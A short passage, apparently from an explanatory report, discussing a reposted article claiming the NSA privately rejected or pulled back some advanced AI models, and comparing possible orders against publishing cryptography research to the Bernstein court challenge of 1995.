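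VandeHei's article, reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice (2026), compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and claims that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. So far, the reports about cryptographic research describe a request. If officials turned it into an order not to publish, they would be restraining a cryptography paper before its release, which Bernstein challenged in court in 1995.
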